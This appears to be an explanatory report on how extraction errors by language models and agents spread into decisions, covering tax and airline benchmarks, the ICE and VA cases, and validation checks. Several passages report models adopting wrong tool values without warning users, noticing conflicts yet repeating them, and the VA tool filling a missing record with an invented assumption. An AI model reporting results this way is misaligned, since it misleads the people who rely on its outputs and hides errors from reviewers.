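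Granite got a branch field wrong for a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland, filling in the route as "U.S." instead of "China". The solver therefore applied domestic baggage fees and returned a total of 2,249 dollars instead of 2,314. Granite made the same error for passengers from Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya, so it seems to have used "U.S." as its own default. Its scores by difficulty support the idea that this field caused many of its wrong answers. Harder airline questions involve more bags, so mistakes about bags should become more common as difficulty rises. Granite scored 59%, 64% and 59% on the three levels, which fits an error in a field that occurs once per trip better than errors about single bags.

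An answer counted as correct only if the total matched exactly, so a fee that was 65 dollars too low was as wrong as one that was 1,000 dollars too low. Exact matching is reasonable for a bill, and it means that s in the formula is close to 1 for every field used to calculate the total. This is one reason why small extraction errors matter so much more here than in a yes-or-no decision with a wide margin.

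Correct facts and faithfully translated rules did not always determine a single fee. In 94 of the 300 airline questions, the program allowed two or three different totals because the policy does not say which of several bags travels free. The researchers therefore added an instruction to choose the lowest total.

Unlike with the airline fees, the separated design had no consistent advantage on the conduct questions. The rules were simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, and almost all the difficulty was in the extraction step, which required judging what a message meant. In the paper's example, the message was a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks the rules, and Granite classified it as unsafe. However, the paper prints the extracted value for substance abuse on duty as "false", which is correct and should have produced "safe". Either the printed value or the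 paper's account of the changed classification is mistaken.

In the NBA questions, the three larger models scored within two points of each other, and all of them failed about half the time. Their similar scores suggest a common cause, such as the translated rules or the schema, although the researchers attribute the modest results to the difficulty of extracting data from complicated transactions. Granite scored 12 to 14 points lower than the larger models, and that gap does seem to come from extraction errors. In one case, a player's previous contract paid 16 million dollars a year and his new one paid 30 million. Granite put the new salary in the field for the old contract, so the program missed a violation of the salary rules.

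Rewording the questions also tests extraction, because the solver always returns the same answer for the same facts. A model rewrote every question in six ways, for example with irrelevant details, misleading context or a frustrated tone. On airline fees, GPT-OSS's score fell from 100% to 98% in the separated design, and from 38% to 27% when it answered directly. In the separated design, the model therefore still extracted most of the facts correctly after the rewording.

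### The 200-dollar digit in the tax case

The IBM researchers give the example of a tax question in which a self-employed person has gross receipts of 29,314 dollars, which Granite extracted as 29,114. According to the paper, this 200-dollar error carried through the business-profit form and the self-employment tax and led to a difference of 1,956 dollars in the final result.

A 200-dollar drop in profit is unlikely to change the result of a US tax calculation by 1,956 dollars. Self-employment tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of profit, so it would fall by about 28 dollars. Income tax on 200 dollars is at most 74 dollars, even at the top federal rate of 37%. Together these come to little more than 100 dollars. Credits that depend on income could add something, but most of them change gradually. A difference of 1,956 dollars would require a threshold at which a whole amount is gained or lost, or an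 error elsewhere in the calculation.

The scores suggest that the rules were faulty too. All four models scored 58% on the easiest tax questions, 28% on the middle level and 7% on the hardest. The misread receipts come from one of the 100 questions at the hardest level, so that question is worth one percentage point. If the rules had been right for this question, the models that read the digit correctly should have scored a point more than Granite, unless Granite made up for it on another question. Their scores were the same, so the answer was probably wrong with the correct digit too, and most of the 1,956 dollars may be the difference between the faulty rules' result and the benchmark's answer. Running the program with 29,314 would show how much each cause contributed, but the paper includes no such run.

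Missing rules in the program could also explain the pattern across difficulty levels. Zhou and colleagues made the tax questions harder by adding tax forms. Each form adds rules to the calculation, so harder questions are more likely to depend on a rule the program lacks.

Even a few mistakes can make the result of a long calculation wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the hardest tax questions with one worked example, it applied 89% of the relevant rules and carried out 98% of those correctly, but got none of the 100 answers right. A misread amount can affect the answer in the same way as a missed rule when each step uses the result of the one before.

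Misread facts did cause some wrong answers on tax when the researchers reworded the questions. Llama's score dropped from 31% to 24% and Granite's to 26%, while GPT-OSS and Qwen scored 29%. On the original wording, though, better extraction could not have raised the score, so an organisation that blamed the extractor for the 69% of wrong results would have been fixing the wrong part.

### One set of errors, several analyses

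The effect of an extraction error depends on the later calculation even when nobody applies rules to single cases. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, tested this with knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities and the relations between them. They used 15 registers of elite families in Denver, the southern United States and Rhodesia, which list each person's clubs. For each register, they combined four text-recognition tools with seven language models to build 28 graphs, and compared each one with a human-verified graph.

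For each graph, they computed the F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of the extracted links between people and clubs, then computed the same network statistics on the extracted and the true graph. The table shows the average size of the error in five statistics for the best and the worst group of extractions.

| Statistic | Error when F1 is 0.92 or higher | Error when F1 is 0.40 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
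| Average number of clubs per person | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Size of the ten largest clubs | 4.1% | 27.7% |
| Density (share of possible links that exist) | 6.0% | 34.8% |
| Number of communities (closely linked groups) | 14.0% | 134.0% |
| Number of separate parts of the network | 46.9% | 269.9% |

The best extractions gave a reliable figure for how many clubs a typical member joined, but a badly wrong count of the separate parts in the network. Misspelt club names can produce this difference. Suppose a man belongs to one club and the model misspells its name. The graph gains a new club with him as its only member. He still has one club, so the average doesn't change, but he and the new club are cut off from everyone else and form an extra part. The true Denver network has only 11 parts, so each extra part adds 9% to the count.

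The matching problem from the benefits case also occurs on a larger scale. An error in a name may seem harmless in one record but change whether a system treats two records as referring to the same thing. In the researchers' sample of wrong links from Denver, 67% came from a small spelling mistake that created a new entity. In Tennessee none did, and the most common mistake, at 49%, was linking a person to the wrong entity from elsewhere in the graph. An agency that searches for duplicate claims by name would be vulnerable to spelling mistakes like those in Denver even if it never used names to calculate a benefit.

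Cai and O'Connor also tried to reproduce these effects with artificial errors, which would save others the work of building a verified graph. Randomly deleting and adding links changed some statistics in the wrong direction. At the lowest accuracy, random errors made the network look 25% denser, while real errors made it look 35% sparser. Unlike real errors, the random links added no new names to the network. Simulated misspellings changed the statistics in the right direction but by too much. At the highest accuracy, they inflated the number of separate parts by 204%, compared with 47% for real errors.

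The result suggests that invented mistakes can give a poor estimate of s. The calculation for the benefits case assumed that every wrong digit is equally likely, but a real extractor may more often confuse net with gross pay, which never causes a denial for this applicant. An agency gets a better estimate by collecting errors its own extractor has made and running them through the rules.

### The word "officer" in ICE's résumé tool

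During a hiring surge in autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort applicants' résumés by whether they had worked in law enforcement. This one field determined which training they received. Former officers took a four-week online course, and everyone else had to attend an eight-week course at a training academy in Georgia. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports that two officials told NBC News the tool placed anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé in the short course.

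Officials said that an AI tool used by ICE classified most of the new applicants as experienced officers, although many had never worked for a police force or federal law-enforcement agency. The misclassified applicants included people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* reports that compliance officers were also misclassified. ICE then reviewed the résumés by hand and began to bring recruits back for the longer academy course, which, according to Gizmodo, covers immigration law and the handling of guns.

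The extent of the harm is unclear. The officials did not know how many recruits had received too little training, or how many of those had gone out to make arrests. They said that field offices train officers further before sending them onto the street, and that the affected recruits had probably received that training. The public account relies on these two unnamed officials. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the events as alleged and lists the tool's developer as unknown. The tool may not have been a language model, since the behaviour the officials described resembles a simple keyword search.

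The tool was only one reason for the thin training. ABC News' *Watchdog finds ICE ‘weakened officer readiness’ by sharply cutting training* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found ICE had abandoned long-standing training safeguards to meet its hiring targets.

If the officials' account is accurate, several features of the case made a field error dangerous. The field had two possible values, each leading to a different course, so any mistake in it put the applicant in the wrong course. Checking that the evidence existed would not have caught the mistake, because the word "officer" did appear in the résumés. The errors were also systematic, since the same misreading affected every applicant whose résumé contained the word. The error rate therefore depended on who applied. A test on former police officers would have found no errors, but a few résumés from compliance officers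 would have exposed the fault.

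## How a wrong field spreads through language models and agents

A rules engine uses a value exactly as it appears in the record, so a given wrong value always has the same effect. A language model that reads the record may detect that the value conflicts with the rest of the case and correct it, leave it unused, or base calculations, text and decisions on it. The outcome can differ between two runs on the same record.

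### When a model repairs an error

A model can often reconstruct damaged text from its context. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, were looking for ways to stop students from giving their assignments to a chatbot. They turned nine university assignments into images with stripes and uneven letters, ran three text-recognition programs on them, and asked ChatGPT to complete each assignment from the resulting text. One program, EasyOCR, made about 56 character errors per 100 characters, but ChatGPT lost only 22.2% of the available marks, compared with 5.6% on clean images. Another program, Tesseract, failed completely on the distorted images, and ChatGPT lost every mark.

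The third program, GOT-OCR2, made fewer character errors than EasyOCR (48 per 100), but ChatGPT lost twice as many marks with its text. The number of wrong characters was therefore a poor guide to the marks lost. The test was small. Each assignment was worth two marks and ChatGPT attempted it once per text, so 22.2% means four marks out of 18. The assignments also averaged 485 words, and a few correctly read phrases can reveal an essay topic. A gross pay figure has no such redundancy, so if the record contains 1,750 instead of 1,150, a model needs other evidence to recover the right number.

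Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, found the same limit in a larger test. They ran ten text-recognition systems on 570 difficult industrial documents and gave the output to one question-answering system. On pages with watermarks, the average recognition score was 80.5%, and the system answered 90.2% of questions correctly. On pages where formatting carries meaning, the recognition score was slightly higher, at 82.9%, but the system answered only 52.8% correctly. Recognition scores and answer accuracy measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how many recognition errors the system corrected. The system answered every question correctly from perfect text, so its wrong answers came from text recognition.

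One document was a contract with a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of 2,000 dollars a day. The older terms, 90 days and 5,000 dollars, were still visible but crossed out. Text recognition copied every character but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model flagged the clause as nonsensical but attributed the problem to the contract's drafters. It could not restore the right terms because the text no longer showed which ones applied.

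The model that does best on clean text may not do best on damaged text. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested five small open-weight models on clean text and on the output of three text recognition programs. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that scored highest on the clean text did not score highest on the recognised text.

A language model's repair can also make an error harder to find. Suppose text recognition turns the pay date 03/06/2026 into "03/0b/2026", and the model returns 03/08/2026. A simple format check would have rejected the garbled date but accepts the repaired one, which is still wrong.

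### When a model accepts an error

An agent often receives an extracted record as the result of a tool call, such as a database lookup. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by replacing correct tool results with plausible wrong ones and counting how often the wrong content reached the final answer. This happened in 68.0% of cases for web searches, 40.1% for document summaries written by another model, and 35.5% for calculations done by a program. Even on questions that a model answered correctly without search, it adopted the wrong search result 56.4% of the time.

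In a smaller search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted the wrong result about half the time, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

Models sometimes noticed an error but did not correct it. When the largest Qwen model adopted a wrong calculation, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of cases and contained the correct number in 64.2%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated wrong search or calculation results warned the user.

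How a wrong value reaches a model also affects whether the model adopts it. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong calculation results that came from a tool, but 1.8% when the same results were presented as information from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call tools, so the source may not explain the whole gap. For search results and summaries, adoption rates were similar for both sources.

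Agents handle an explicit error better than a plausible wrong value. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents that must chain many tools, agents reused a faulty tool's value in 42.2% of cases when the value was plausible, and never when the tool reported an error. An extractor that returns an error for an unreadable field is therefore safer than one that guesses. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents given persistently misleading results can do worse than agents given no evidence.

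The experiment closest to a single wrong field is in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026). An agent handled simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. In half the runs, software changed one detail of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as replacing London with Manchester or one patient's number with another's. The tool then returned correct information for the wrong value. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, where both runs in a pair used the same task and model. A program judged the answers.

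The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that an agent got right without the change, it got 286 (55.4%) wrong with the change. In more than half of these failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, although it had chosen the right value itself in nearly all of them.

These figures are limited evidence about current systems because the seven models are old, the instructions did not list the details each tool required, and the tools were simulated. The high error rate when the software altered nothing reflects these conditions. Two models showed almost no effect, but only because they rarely made a valid tool call for the software to alter.

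### From a figure to an action

The invented benefits case shows how an error becomes harder to find as it moves through a chain. Suppose an agent replaces the rules engine and works in steps, and each step receives only the text written by the previous step. The pay stub shows gross pay of $1,150, deductions of $210 and net pay of $940.

**Extracted figure.** The model misreads the gross pay as 1,750 dollars. The stub's other figures show the error, because 1,750 minus the 210 in deductions is not the 940 in net pay. But the schema has no fields for deductions or net pay, so neither figure enters the record.

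The agent calculates a monthly income of 3,791.67 dollars. Neither this figure nor the correct one would appear on the stub, so searching the document for it cannot show whether it is right. To check it, a person must know the pay frequency and reverse the calculation.

The agent writes in its case summary that the household's earnings are well above the limit for three people, but it leaves out the figure. The household is actually $108.33 below the limit.

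The agent recommends denial because of excess income. Any income above 2,600 dollars would lead to the same recommendation, so nobody can identify the misread digit from that alone.

**Action.** The agent sends the denial letter and closes the case. The case now appears as closed in other software, and the household must appeal to reopen it.

The evidence disappears because not every step receives the record and the stub. If every step did, an agent writing the recommendation could still compare the pay with the deductions, though the experiments with wrong tool results suggest it might not.

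### The Hallucination Snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this loss in a chain of four agents that analyse company finances. The Researcher copies figures from company filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns them into a short report, and the Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

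The paper's opening example uses a wrong figure for Boeing's cost of sales, 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the Writer attributes it to supply-chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the analysis as sound. An 8.3% rise implies costs of about 65.7 billion the year before, so the report explains an increase when the correct figure would have shown a fall of about 4%.

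Singh and Pawar describe how a wrong figure starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. Their experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions with known answers about company filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

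They then tried two ways of finding the errors in each agent's text. GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures. The table shows the percentage of the 346 errors each method found.

| Text | GPT-4o, no sources | Program with reference figures | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
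| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The biggest drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer made little difference because it changed little of the text. Both methods missed 23.7% of the errors in the final report. Some of these may have done no harm, because an error also counts as missed if the Writer left the figure out of the report. In a separate run without any checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures reached the final report.

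The paper's best-known numbers come from that second experiment, in which the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A checking program, or gate, at each of the three hand-overs compared the numbers with reference figures, flagged the wrong ones and instructed the next agent to use the corrected values. The escape rate is the share of the 346 errors that a gate did not flag.

| Hand-over | State of the error | Wrong figures still in the text | Flagged by the gate | Escape rate |
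|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | Raw fact | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to Writer | Derived figure | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to Reviewer | Narrative | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Errors become harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but Singh and Pawar's data do not support their interpretation of the last rate as evidence that such errors are almost impossible to recover. By the third hand-over, only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the text, largely because the earlier gates had already prompted corrections, so even a perfect third gate could have flagged little more than that. Of the wrong figures still present at each hand-over, the gates flagged roughly 78%, 74% and 43%, so an escape rate near 57% is a better estimate for the last step than 89.3%.

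The paper predicts how many errors survive by multiplying the three gates' escape rates, which gives 10.6%. The measured figure was 16.2%. Multiplying assumes that the gates miss errors independently, but they mostly caught the same ones. The first gate flagged 75.4% of errors, and all three together flagged only 76.9%.

The gates still reduced the share of wrong figures that survived from 60.7% with no check to 16.2%, and 96 of the 140 reports contained none of the planted errors. With a single check after the last agent, 58.4% survived and 28 reports contained none of the planted errors. But this check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them, so the result is weak evidence about a final check that can stop a payment or return a case. In the first experiment, a similar program found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's text, so many errors were still detectable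 at the end.

The study's gates had reference figures, which an organisation usually lacks for a new document. Its agents passed on free text, whereas an extraction system can pass on the record itself. Singh and Pawar did not test passing on the record, but they note that it might prevent much of the loss.

A chain of dependent steps can also occur within extraction, when a requested value has to be calculated. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs of coding agents on ExtractBench Pro and found that a single mistake at any stage was enough to make the result wrong. The broadcasting report with the missed limit is an example. It asks for a weekly total of audience points. The system has to select the programmes active that week, cap each programme's points, and add the points from two measured sub-channels:

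192 + 27 + 35 = 254.

One programme has 26 points, but a limit of two points for each of its ten advertising slots reduces them to 20. If the system misses the limit, the total becomes 260, which looks reasonable because it is only about 2% off. ChatGPT could recover from many misread characters in the essay assignments because the text was redundant, but a sum has no redundancy, since each number contributes directly to the result.

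### Small changes and different runs

Even with correct data, a system made of several model calls may produce different outputs when it runs again on the same input. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measured how such differences spread through two conversational systems that businesses use and a public question-answering system. The first business system ran 500 queries three times each, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. In 92.4% of the comparisons between runs of the same query, at least one step produced a different output. Most of these differences affected only the content of the outputs, but in 12.9% of comparisons the system made a different choice about what to do next.

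This variation makes it harder to measure s, the chance in the previous section's formula that a field error changes the decision. Running a rules engine once on the right record and once on the wrong record shows whether a particular error changes the decision. An agent's two decisions may differ even if the error had no effect, so an organisation has to run each record several times and compare how often each decision occurs. The same noise appears in Gurram's experiment, where the agent was wrong without the altered value and right with it in 47 of the 1,085 pairs.

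Nilayam and Nayak describe each link between two steps by its sensitivity, the average of

change in the later step's output ÷ change in the earlier step's output.

The measure of change depends on the type of value. For a number, it is the difference between the two values divided by the larger one. For a category such as approve or deny, it is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. A link with a sensitivity above 1 is an amplifier, and one below 1 is an absorber.

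In the benefits case, misreading the pay as 1,105 dollars changes it by 3.9% but changes the payment by 16.1%. The sensitivity, which is the ratio of the second change to the first, is about 4, so the formula amplifies the error. The sensitivity of the decision is 0 if the model reads the pay as 1,190 dollars, which is still under the limit, and 12.5 if it reads 1,250 dollars, which is over it.

Similar jumps occurred in real systems. In the first system, one step rewrites the user's question and the next searches for documents. Most changes shrank between these steps, with a median sensitivity of 0.65, but a minority grew, in some cases because changing a single word in the search query brought back different documents. These larger changes raised the average sensitivity to 1.13, so the average alone would suggest that changes pass through at about their original size.

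Sensitivities multiply along a chain, so a later step can offset amplification by an earlier one. The link from rewriting to search was an amplifier on average, but the combined sensitivity from rewriting to the final answer was only 0.37. In the second system, the links into the step that ranks search results had sensitivities of up to 9, but the link from ranking to the written answer had a sensitivity of 0.34.

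Some fields affect which path the system takes. When the researchers flipped a field that indicates whether the system should search the web, 75.9% of runs took a different path. When they changed the instructions for rewriting questions, 37.5% did, compared with 12.9% for repeated runs. From this difference, they conclude that changes in an early step cause later steps to diverge. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the researchers chose queries for being close to a boundary between paths, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

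The public system follows a fixed sequence of steps, and its path did not change in any of 1,500 comparisons, though its outputs still varied. An organisation can therefore rule out changes of path by fixing the order of steps in code, but a model may still return a different value within a step. Sensitivity measures difference rather than error, so a system that ignores a wrong field and one that ignores a corrected field both get a low score.

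### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to help decide which contracts to cancel. President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, and the VA had tens of thousands. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote the tool. He had no background in health care or government and finished a first version on his second day, according to ProPublica, which obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool marked.

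The tool made two passes over each contract. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract.

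In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had received an outdated version of the contract, and in others it had picked an unrelated number from the page. Public databases already held the correct values, so this extraction was unnecessary.

In the second pass, the model saw the opening of the contract again, so it did not depend entirely on the first pass. It was told to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but not what that included or how a hospital works. The tool therefore marked contracts for internet service. In nearly every justification the model mentioned direct patient care, and in a third of them it stated that the VA could do the work itself. Bad instructions explain many of the marks. The wrong values may have had little influence on this step, though they could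 still have affected anyone who used the list to look for large savings.

For one contract, the first pass returned "not found" for every field, but the model still marked the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A rules engine that required a description of the service would have stopped at this record. The agents in PlanBench-XL never reused a value after an explicit failure, but here the model had no value to reuse and supplied an assumption instead.

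Lavingia acknowledged mistakes in the code. He said VA staff later corrected the errors in contract values and no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary said agency employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times.

How much the tool's errors affected the outcome remains unclear. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica's June 2025 report identified at least two dozen of these that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. But a contract's presence on the list does not show that the tool caused its cancellation. The VA said that it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and members of Congress had asked for details but not received them. Many employees said they could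 not see who made the final decisions. Some recalled having little time to defend a contract, in one case a few hours, but those accounts concern reviews before Lavingia joined. Without a record of what the reviewers saw and why they made their decisions, nobody outside the agency can tell whether they caught the errors or acted on them.

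## Automatic checks between extraction and decision

Between extraction and decision, software can compare a value with the type the schema allows, a plausible range, other fields, a second document, an official register, or a second model's reading of the same page. Each check detects only the errors that make its comparison fail. The Department of Veterans Affairs could have caught its incorrect $34 million contract values without anyone reading a contract, because public databases held the correct figures.

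### Schema, format and range checks

A schema check confirms that the required fields are present and hold values of the right type. In the benefits case, it rejects a household size of "unknown". It accepts "weekly" as the pay frequency, because weekly is one of the four values the field allows.

Checking the structure of the output rarely finds errors. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, tested two small models from 2024 on two collections of shop receipts. At most 2% of the records were entirely correct, yet the structure check removed no records in three of the four tests and 0.9% in the fourth.

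A range check rejects a gross pay of 115,000 dollars, which the model might return if it lost the decimal point in 1,150.00. It accepts 1,750 if the model misreads a digit, and it accepts 1,150 dollars a week if the model gets the pay period wrong, because that is an ordinary weekly wage. A narrower range would catch more errors but would also reject correct values for applicants with unusual pay.

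Some identifiers contain check digits, which software can recalculate from the rest of the number. The check digits in an international bank account number (IBAN) reveal any single misread digit, but not whether the account belongs to the applicant.

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC combined type, range, check-digit and arithmetic rules with other signals to predict which extracted values were right. The rules added little because the wrong values were well formed and the test documents had no identifiers with check digits. A value's absence from the page was a much stronger sign of error.

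### Valid JSON without the required content

A record can pass a format check with almost nothing in it. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew and a compliance dashboard. A language model received the whole log in a single prompt and had to return the whole summary in JSON, a common text format for structured records. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which listed the sections a summary must contain. Required sections lacked subfields or held empty lists, so the next crew could have mistaken a missing list of events for a quiet shift.

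The engineers checked which output fields already had values in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, entry numbers and the severity assigned by the operator. Ordinary code now copies those fields. The model fills in only the fields that need interpretation, such as which section an entry belongs in, and attaches each answer to an entry number. Code then builds the summary from the log and adds the model's answers. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the conflict.

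This design raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to 47%. In every remaining failure, the operator had logged no system conditions, and the software had left sections empty. The engineers changed the software to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. The share rose to 73% and then to 100%.

The test used 15 synthetic logs, so these percentages represent 7, 11 and 15 summaries. A summary met the contract if each section had content, even if the model had classified the events incorrectly. The remedy also relies on structured sources. Code can copy a timestamp from a log without error, but a model still has to read a scanned pay stub.

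### Arithmetic between fields

A gross pay misread as 1,750 dollars conflicts with the deductions and net pay on the applicant's stub, but the agency's schema does not include either field. If the agency adds them, software can test whether gross minus deductions equals net in every record. The test also catches gross pay misread as 1,105 dollars, which a range check would miss because it is too close to the true value.

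Arithmetic checks can also catch a lost minus sign. In a sample bank statement that Lonkar constructed, a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees takes the balance from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250. If the model ignores the parentheses that mark the payment as negative, the running balance no longer adds up.

Hemmer and colleagues measured how many errors such checks miss. After further training on labelled receipts, one of their models got 74 of every 100 receipts in the CORD collection entirely right. The arithmetic check passed 85 of the 100, including 14 with a wrong field, so it caught 12 of the 26 faulty receipts and rejected three correct ones. In the SROIE collection, where the taxes are more complicated, 74.7% of the receipts that passed every check still contained an error.

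A wrong record can pass in several ways. Some fields, such as the name of an item, appear in no equation. The software skips an equation when one of its values is missing, so an omission can disable the check. It also calculates some missing totals from the line items, and a calculated total always agrees with them. Conversely, 3.5% of the hand-corrected CORD records and 4.5% of the SROIE ones broke a rule. The reasons included commas and full stops that the software misinterpreted, discounts printed only as a percentage, and errors in the shop's own sums.

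When a record fails, asking the model again until the sums work can let more wrong records through. Hemmer and colleagues tried this with a model that they had not trained on receipts. With one answer per CORD receipt, 44% of receipts passed, and 4.5% of the passing answers were entirely right. With 16 answers, 83% of receipts had at least one that passed, but only 3.6% of the passing answers selected were entirely right. The share of all receipts that passed with a wrong field rose from 42% to 80%. A stronger model would do better, but each retry would still be another chance to satisfy the equations by accident.

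### Second documents and registers

The sum on the stub does not include pay frequency, so a record with "weekly" also passes the arithmetic check. The agency needs evidence from outside the stub. Suppose the applicant also submits the previous stub, dated 14 days earlier, and employers report wages to a register each quarter. The register shows 6,900 dollars for the last quarter, which had six paydays.

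For the correct record, the software expects quarterly wages of

1,150 × 26 / 4 = 7,475 dollars,

which is 8.3% above the register. Because a quarter can contain six or seven two-weekly paydays, the agency allows a difference of 10%. The table shows what each check does with five errors from the benefits case.

| Error in the record | Schema and range | Sum on the stub | Previous stub | Wage register |
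|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay read as 1,105 | Missed | Caught | Caught if pay is steady | Missed |
| Net pay of 940 in the gross pay field | Missed | Caught | Caught if pay is steady | Caught |
| Pay frequency read as weekly | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Pay frequency read as twice a month | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Household size read as 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

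Misreading the pay frequency as "weekly" would imply pay of 14,950 dollars a quarter, more than twice the register's figure. It would also conflict with the previous stub, unless the applicant left out one in between. "Twice a month" is harder to catch, and it leads to the household being overpaid by 57.50 dollars a month. Paydays on that schedule are 13 to 16 days apart, so a 14-day gap fits. Six payments of 1,150 dollars also match the register exactly, so the register agrees better with the wrong record than with the correct one.

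Wage evidence cannot confirm the household size. For that, the software could count the people named on the form or consult a population register.

A comparison between documents must use values that mean the same thing. Lonkar points out that an invoice total should match the gross amount on the customer's payment advice, not the net amount after deductions. The two readings should also be independent. If one model extracts two pay stubs and mistakes net pay for gross pay on both, the values will agree even though both are wrong. Checking against a register avoids this problem, but the register can be months out of date, and the look-up works only if the extracted identity number is right.

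### A second model as grader

A second model can check fields that can't be checked with an equation or against a register. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a grader built at the document-storage company Box for contract data such as the parties, the expiry date and the governing law. The grader receives the same text and field list as the extractor, plus the extractor's values. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each field and a corrected value where it finds an error.

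On a public set of contracts that legal experts had labelled, the grader's values matched the reference in 80.5% of cases and the extractor's in 73.3%. On hard cases, the grader's matched in 76.6% and the extractor's in 61.1%. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one from scratch.

The grader and the extractor agreed in 86.3% of cases, but the extractor was right in only 73.3%. The grader therefore agreed with a wrong value in at least 13.0% of cases, or about half of the extractor's errors. On hard cases, the figure was at least 17.3%. The grader saw the extractor's answer before giving its own, which may have led it to the same mistakes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may share fewer or more errors.

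Box also uses the grader to monitor live extractions, because privacy rules prevent it from logging customers' documents. If the grader marks a wrong extraction as correct, the monitoring counts it as a success.

Language models used to check figures can raise too many false alarms. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, asked language models whether the financial statements of large US companies were numerically consistent, and gave them a checklist of relations to examine. Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the error-free statements. In one run, the model raised no false alarms and found every planted error when the figures were exact. When Panda rounded the figures, as published accounts do, the model found 79.0% of the errors.

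### How often two models make the same mistake

If two models make different mistakes, comparing their answers exposes most of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases in which both are wrong. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, that share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

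Two extractors that each get 5% of fields wrong would both be wrong on 0.25% of fields if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both be wrong on 1.7%.

One small study of extraction found a higher correlation than that. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 fields from eight papers on knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on one or two fields, but both were wrong on 15, a correlation of about 0.63. The models may have given different wrong values for some of those 15 fields, and a comparison would have exposed those errors. However, they also gave the same incomplete answer on nearly all of the 28 fields where both were partly right, and an agreement check would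 have accepted those answers.

Different language models tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

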